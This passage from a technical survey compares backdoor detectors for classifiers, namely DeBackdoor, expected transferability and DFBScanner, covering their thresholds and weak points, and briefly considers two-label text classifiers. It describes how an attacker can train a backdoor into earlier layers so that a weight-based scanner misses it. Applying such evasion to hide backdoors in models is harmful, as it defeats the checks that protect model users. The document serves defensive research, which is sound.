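Like the pairwise detector, *DeBackdoor* cannot easily optimise a plain count of misclassified pictures, so it uses a smoothed success rate. For each picture with the trigger, let d be the score of the intended label minus the highest score among the other labels. The smoothed success rate is the average of

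1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

over the pictures. A large λ makes each term nearly 0 or 1, as in the ordinary rate, while a smaller λ lets the search detect gradual progress. The paper recommends λ = 0.6. If the scores were probabilities, d could not exceed 1 and the smoothed rate could not exceed 65%, so the reported rates near 100% must come from scores on a wider scale.

The search uses simulated annealing, which needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. The program keeps any change that improves the score. It also keeps some changes that worsen the score, often at first and then more and more rarely, which helps it escape from triggers that no single small change can improve. The patch search takes 10,000 steps on 32 pictures.

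*DeBackdoor*, searching one source class at a time, separated clean models from all-to-all ones with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for both WaNet and LIRA on three datasets. Every class is a source in these attacks, so the defender needs to search only one. With ten classes, that means checking nine possible targets, which would take less than three minutes at the reported 17.6 seconds per label for WaNet on CIFAR-10. A one-to-one backdoor could have any class as its source, so the defender would have to search all 90 source-target pairs, which would take about 26 minutes.

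An area of 1.00 shows that some threshold separates the clean models from the backdoored ones, but not that a threshold of 95% does. For LIRA, the best all-to-all triggers had an average smoothed rate of 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on traffic signs, so a threshold of 95% would miss at least some of these models and probably most of them. A threshold of 55% would lie between the clean and backdoored averages for both attacks on all three datasets, but a defender could know this only after scanning both clean and backdoored models.

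The comparison with clean models may also be too favourable to the scanner. The clean averages are identical, to one decimal place, in the all-to-one and all-to-all experiments. A search on one source class should usually find more successful triggers, even in a clean model, because a single pair of classes is easier to confuse. The identical figures suggest that the clean models were scored in the setting that is easier for the scanner, where one trigger has to work on all classes.

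*DeBackdoor* also depends on a limit on trigger size, because a large enough patch can force any label on a clean model by covering the original object with a new one. This happened on handwritten digits, where the search allowed patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels in 28 × 28 pictures. The triggers it found in clean models were mostly in the middle, over the digit. The area under the ROC curve fell to 0.90, and the scanner correctly identified 94.4% of the target labels. When it was wrong, it always chose the digit 8, which is easy to create by adding strokes to other digits.

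Across four datasets and three kinds of trigger, *DeBackdoor* detected 74% to 100% of one-to-one backdoors, in which the trigger sends inputs from one source class to one target label. It flagged at most 4% of clean models. Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of the same backdoors. But *DeBackdoor* can only find the kinds of trigger it searches for. Its search for WaNet, for example, uses the same warping formula as the attack, with grid sizes from the original attack paper. The *DeBackdoor* paper compares the method to antivirus software, which may miss a new threat until someone adds a description of it.

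### A threshold of one half

Expected transferability (ET) is meant to provide a threshold that requires neither reference models nor a choice of trigger size. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis developed it for models with two labels, for which Neural Cleanse always gives the same index. For each clean picture, the program searches for the smallest change that alters its label. It then makes the same change to other pictures from that class and counts how many of their labels also change. Because there may be several nearly smallest changes, it repeats the search from different starting points until four searches in a row find no new affected pictures. ET is the average share of pictures affected.

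If ET is above ½, the program marks the other label as a target. The number comes from a short calculation. Take two random pictures of the same class. Let M be the probability that each picture's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither change works on the other. The chance of a change working is ET in either direction, and adding the two directions gives 2 × ET = 1 − N + M, so

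ET = ½ + ½ (M − N)

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when the changes found for two pictures are more likely to both work on each other's picture than to both fail. In a clean model, the smallest change for one picture is usually tailored to it and fails on the other, but in a backdoored model, a change close to the trigger should work on both.

The equation is exact, but whether M or N is larger depends on the search. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis prove that M approaches zero as the search gets closer to the true smallest change for each picture. Two pictures almost never need changes of exactly the same size, so a change that is optimal for one will not be optimal for the other. The proof does not assume a clean model, so with a perfect search ET could fall to ½ or below in a backdoored model too.

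The method needs a good search, but not a perfect one. Let ε be the most by which the program's changes can exceed the smallest possible size. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis prove that ET is 1 if the trigger always works and its size is at most ε. For a larger trigger, they offer only an intuitive argument, so the guarantee behind the threshold of ½ depends on trigger size even though the threshold itself does not. In the clean case, their proof that ET cannot exceed ½ covers only a simplified classifier, and they rely on experiments for real networks.

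Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested the method on two-class models trained on six image datasets, using 20 clean pictures per class for detection. With a search for faint perturbations, the method found every target in 136 of 145 models that had such triggers, and flagged none of the 145 clean models. With Neural Cleanse's search for patches, it found every target in 103 of 105 backdoored models, but flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. The same threshold worked on all six datasets, while no single limit on trigger size could.

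With more than two labels, the method tests each label in turn and pools the pictures from all the other classes. The highest ET in each model was between 0.65 and 0.99 for models with one, two or three triggers, each with its own target, and 0.27 or less for the three clean models. Additional triggers do not cause masking because the method never compares one label's ET with another's. However, there was only one model for each dataset and number of triggers, and the highest ET does not show whether the method found every target.

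Pooling the classes should make the method fail against a single all-to-all trigger, for the same reason Neural Cleanse does. When it tests label 7, a change based on the trigger can transfer only if both pictures are 6s, which has a 1 in 81 chance. The other pictures should behave as in a clean model, so ET would stay far below ½.

The defender could calculate ET for each class pair instead. The trigger would then transfer between 6s, and their ET for label 7 should be high. But a ten-class model has 90 such pairs, and each gives a clean model another chance to exceed the threshold, which stays at ½ however many classes there are. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis' clean CIFAR-10 models suggest how often this might happen. They trained one model for each of the 45 possible combinations of two classes, and each model has two directions to test, which also makes 90 pairs. The patch search flagged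 six of the 45 models, so at least six of the 90 pairs exceeded ½. If pairs in a ten-class model behaved similarly, nearly every clean model would cause a false alarm.

The defender could also count any change of label as a success. An all-to-all trigger changes the label of almost every picture, so it should then have a high ET even when the classes are pooled. This follows from the definition, not from an experiment. A high ET would reveal the backdoor, but the defender would still have to find out where the trigger sends each class.

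### The final layer compared with clean models

DFBScanner, the detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, does not run the model at all. It reads the weights and biases of the final layer, where the network turns the features it has extracted into a logit for each class:

logit of class i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Here f(x) is the list of features for picture x, w_i holds the weights for class i, and b_i is that class's bias. Training on a poisoned picture has to raise the target's logit above all the others. It can do this by aligning the target's weights with the trigger's features, raising the target's bias, or both. Which happens depends on the attack and the architecture, so no single measurement is reliable. In one network the target had the largest average weight, while in another its average weight was ordinary but its bias was the highest.

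DFBScanner starts with 12 measurements for each label, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias. It adds four rescaled versions of each and two combinations, for a total of 62 indicators. It selects a set of these that works well for the architecture and dataset, and averages them into one score per label. It then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the scanner flags the model.

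The detector flagged all 120 all-to-all models in its test, which covered ten attacks and six architectures on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The 864 backdoored models used to configure it each had one target label, so they included no all-to-all attacks. In the larger set of clean models, it wrongly flagged 7.1% of those for CIFAR-10 and 0.7% of those for traffic signs. A scan took about a millisecond.

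This is the strongest all-to-all result among the four methods, and it shows that a defender with clean models can detect a backdoor even when no label is clean. But the verdict applies only to the model as a whole. DFBScanner names the highest-scoring label as the target, which is incomplete when all ten labels are targets. Cosine similarity would also miss a change that multiplied every label's score by the same factor. The paper attributes the result to anomalies in every class's parameters, but those anomalies must have been uneven enough to change the proportions among the scores.

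Preparing the standard requires many trained models. Besides the backdoored models, the configuration used 160 clean ones, all trained with the same datasets and architectures as the test models. A defender without such a collection can use DFBScanner to look for unusual models in a batch of downloads. With three backdoored and 21 clean models for each CIFAR-10 architecture (12.5% backdoored), it found 17 of the 18 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. This approach compares models instead of labels, so enough similarly backdoored models in a batch could hide one another, just as multiple target labels can within a single model.

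An attacker can keep the backdoor out of the final layer. In one experiment, the attacker copied the final layer of a clean model, kept it fixed and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner then detected only 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the traffic-sign models. The attack success rate fell by eight to nine percentage points and clean accuracy by two to three.

### Text classifiers with two labels

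Many text classifiers have only two labels, such as positive and negative for a film review. A defender then needs a fixed standard even if they expect only one backdoor. Testing class pairs does not help, because two labels form only two pairs, and both may be infected.

The image methods do not transfer directly to text because they improve a trigger by changing pixel values slightly, and a word cannot be changed slightly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that their gradient search may therefore not perform well on language, and suggest genetic algorithms instead. Simulated annealing might also work, since it can replace one word at a time and needs only the classifier's output.

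A standard based on success rates would still require limits on the trigger. Adding "a complete waste of two hours" to a favourable review may make a classifier with no backdoor label the review negative, arguably correctly. The defender would have to decide how long a trigger may be and which words it may contain before treating a high success rate as evidence of a backdoor.

DFBScanner examines weights instead of searching over words, but some of its indicators stop working with two labels. One group divides each label's distance from the average by the range between the highest and lowest labels, which always gives one half when there are two labels. Another group divides the deviation by the standard deviation, which with two labels shows only which label is higher. Like Neural Cleanse's index, the 24 indicators in these two groups fail because they measure labels only against each other.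 The unscaled weights and biases still contain information, but the detector's published tests used datasets with at least ten labels.
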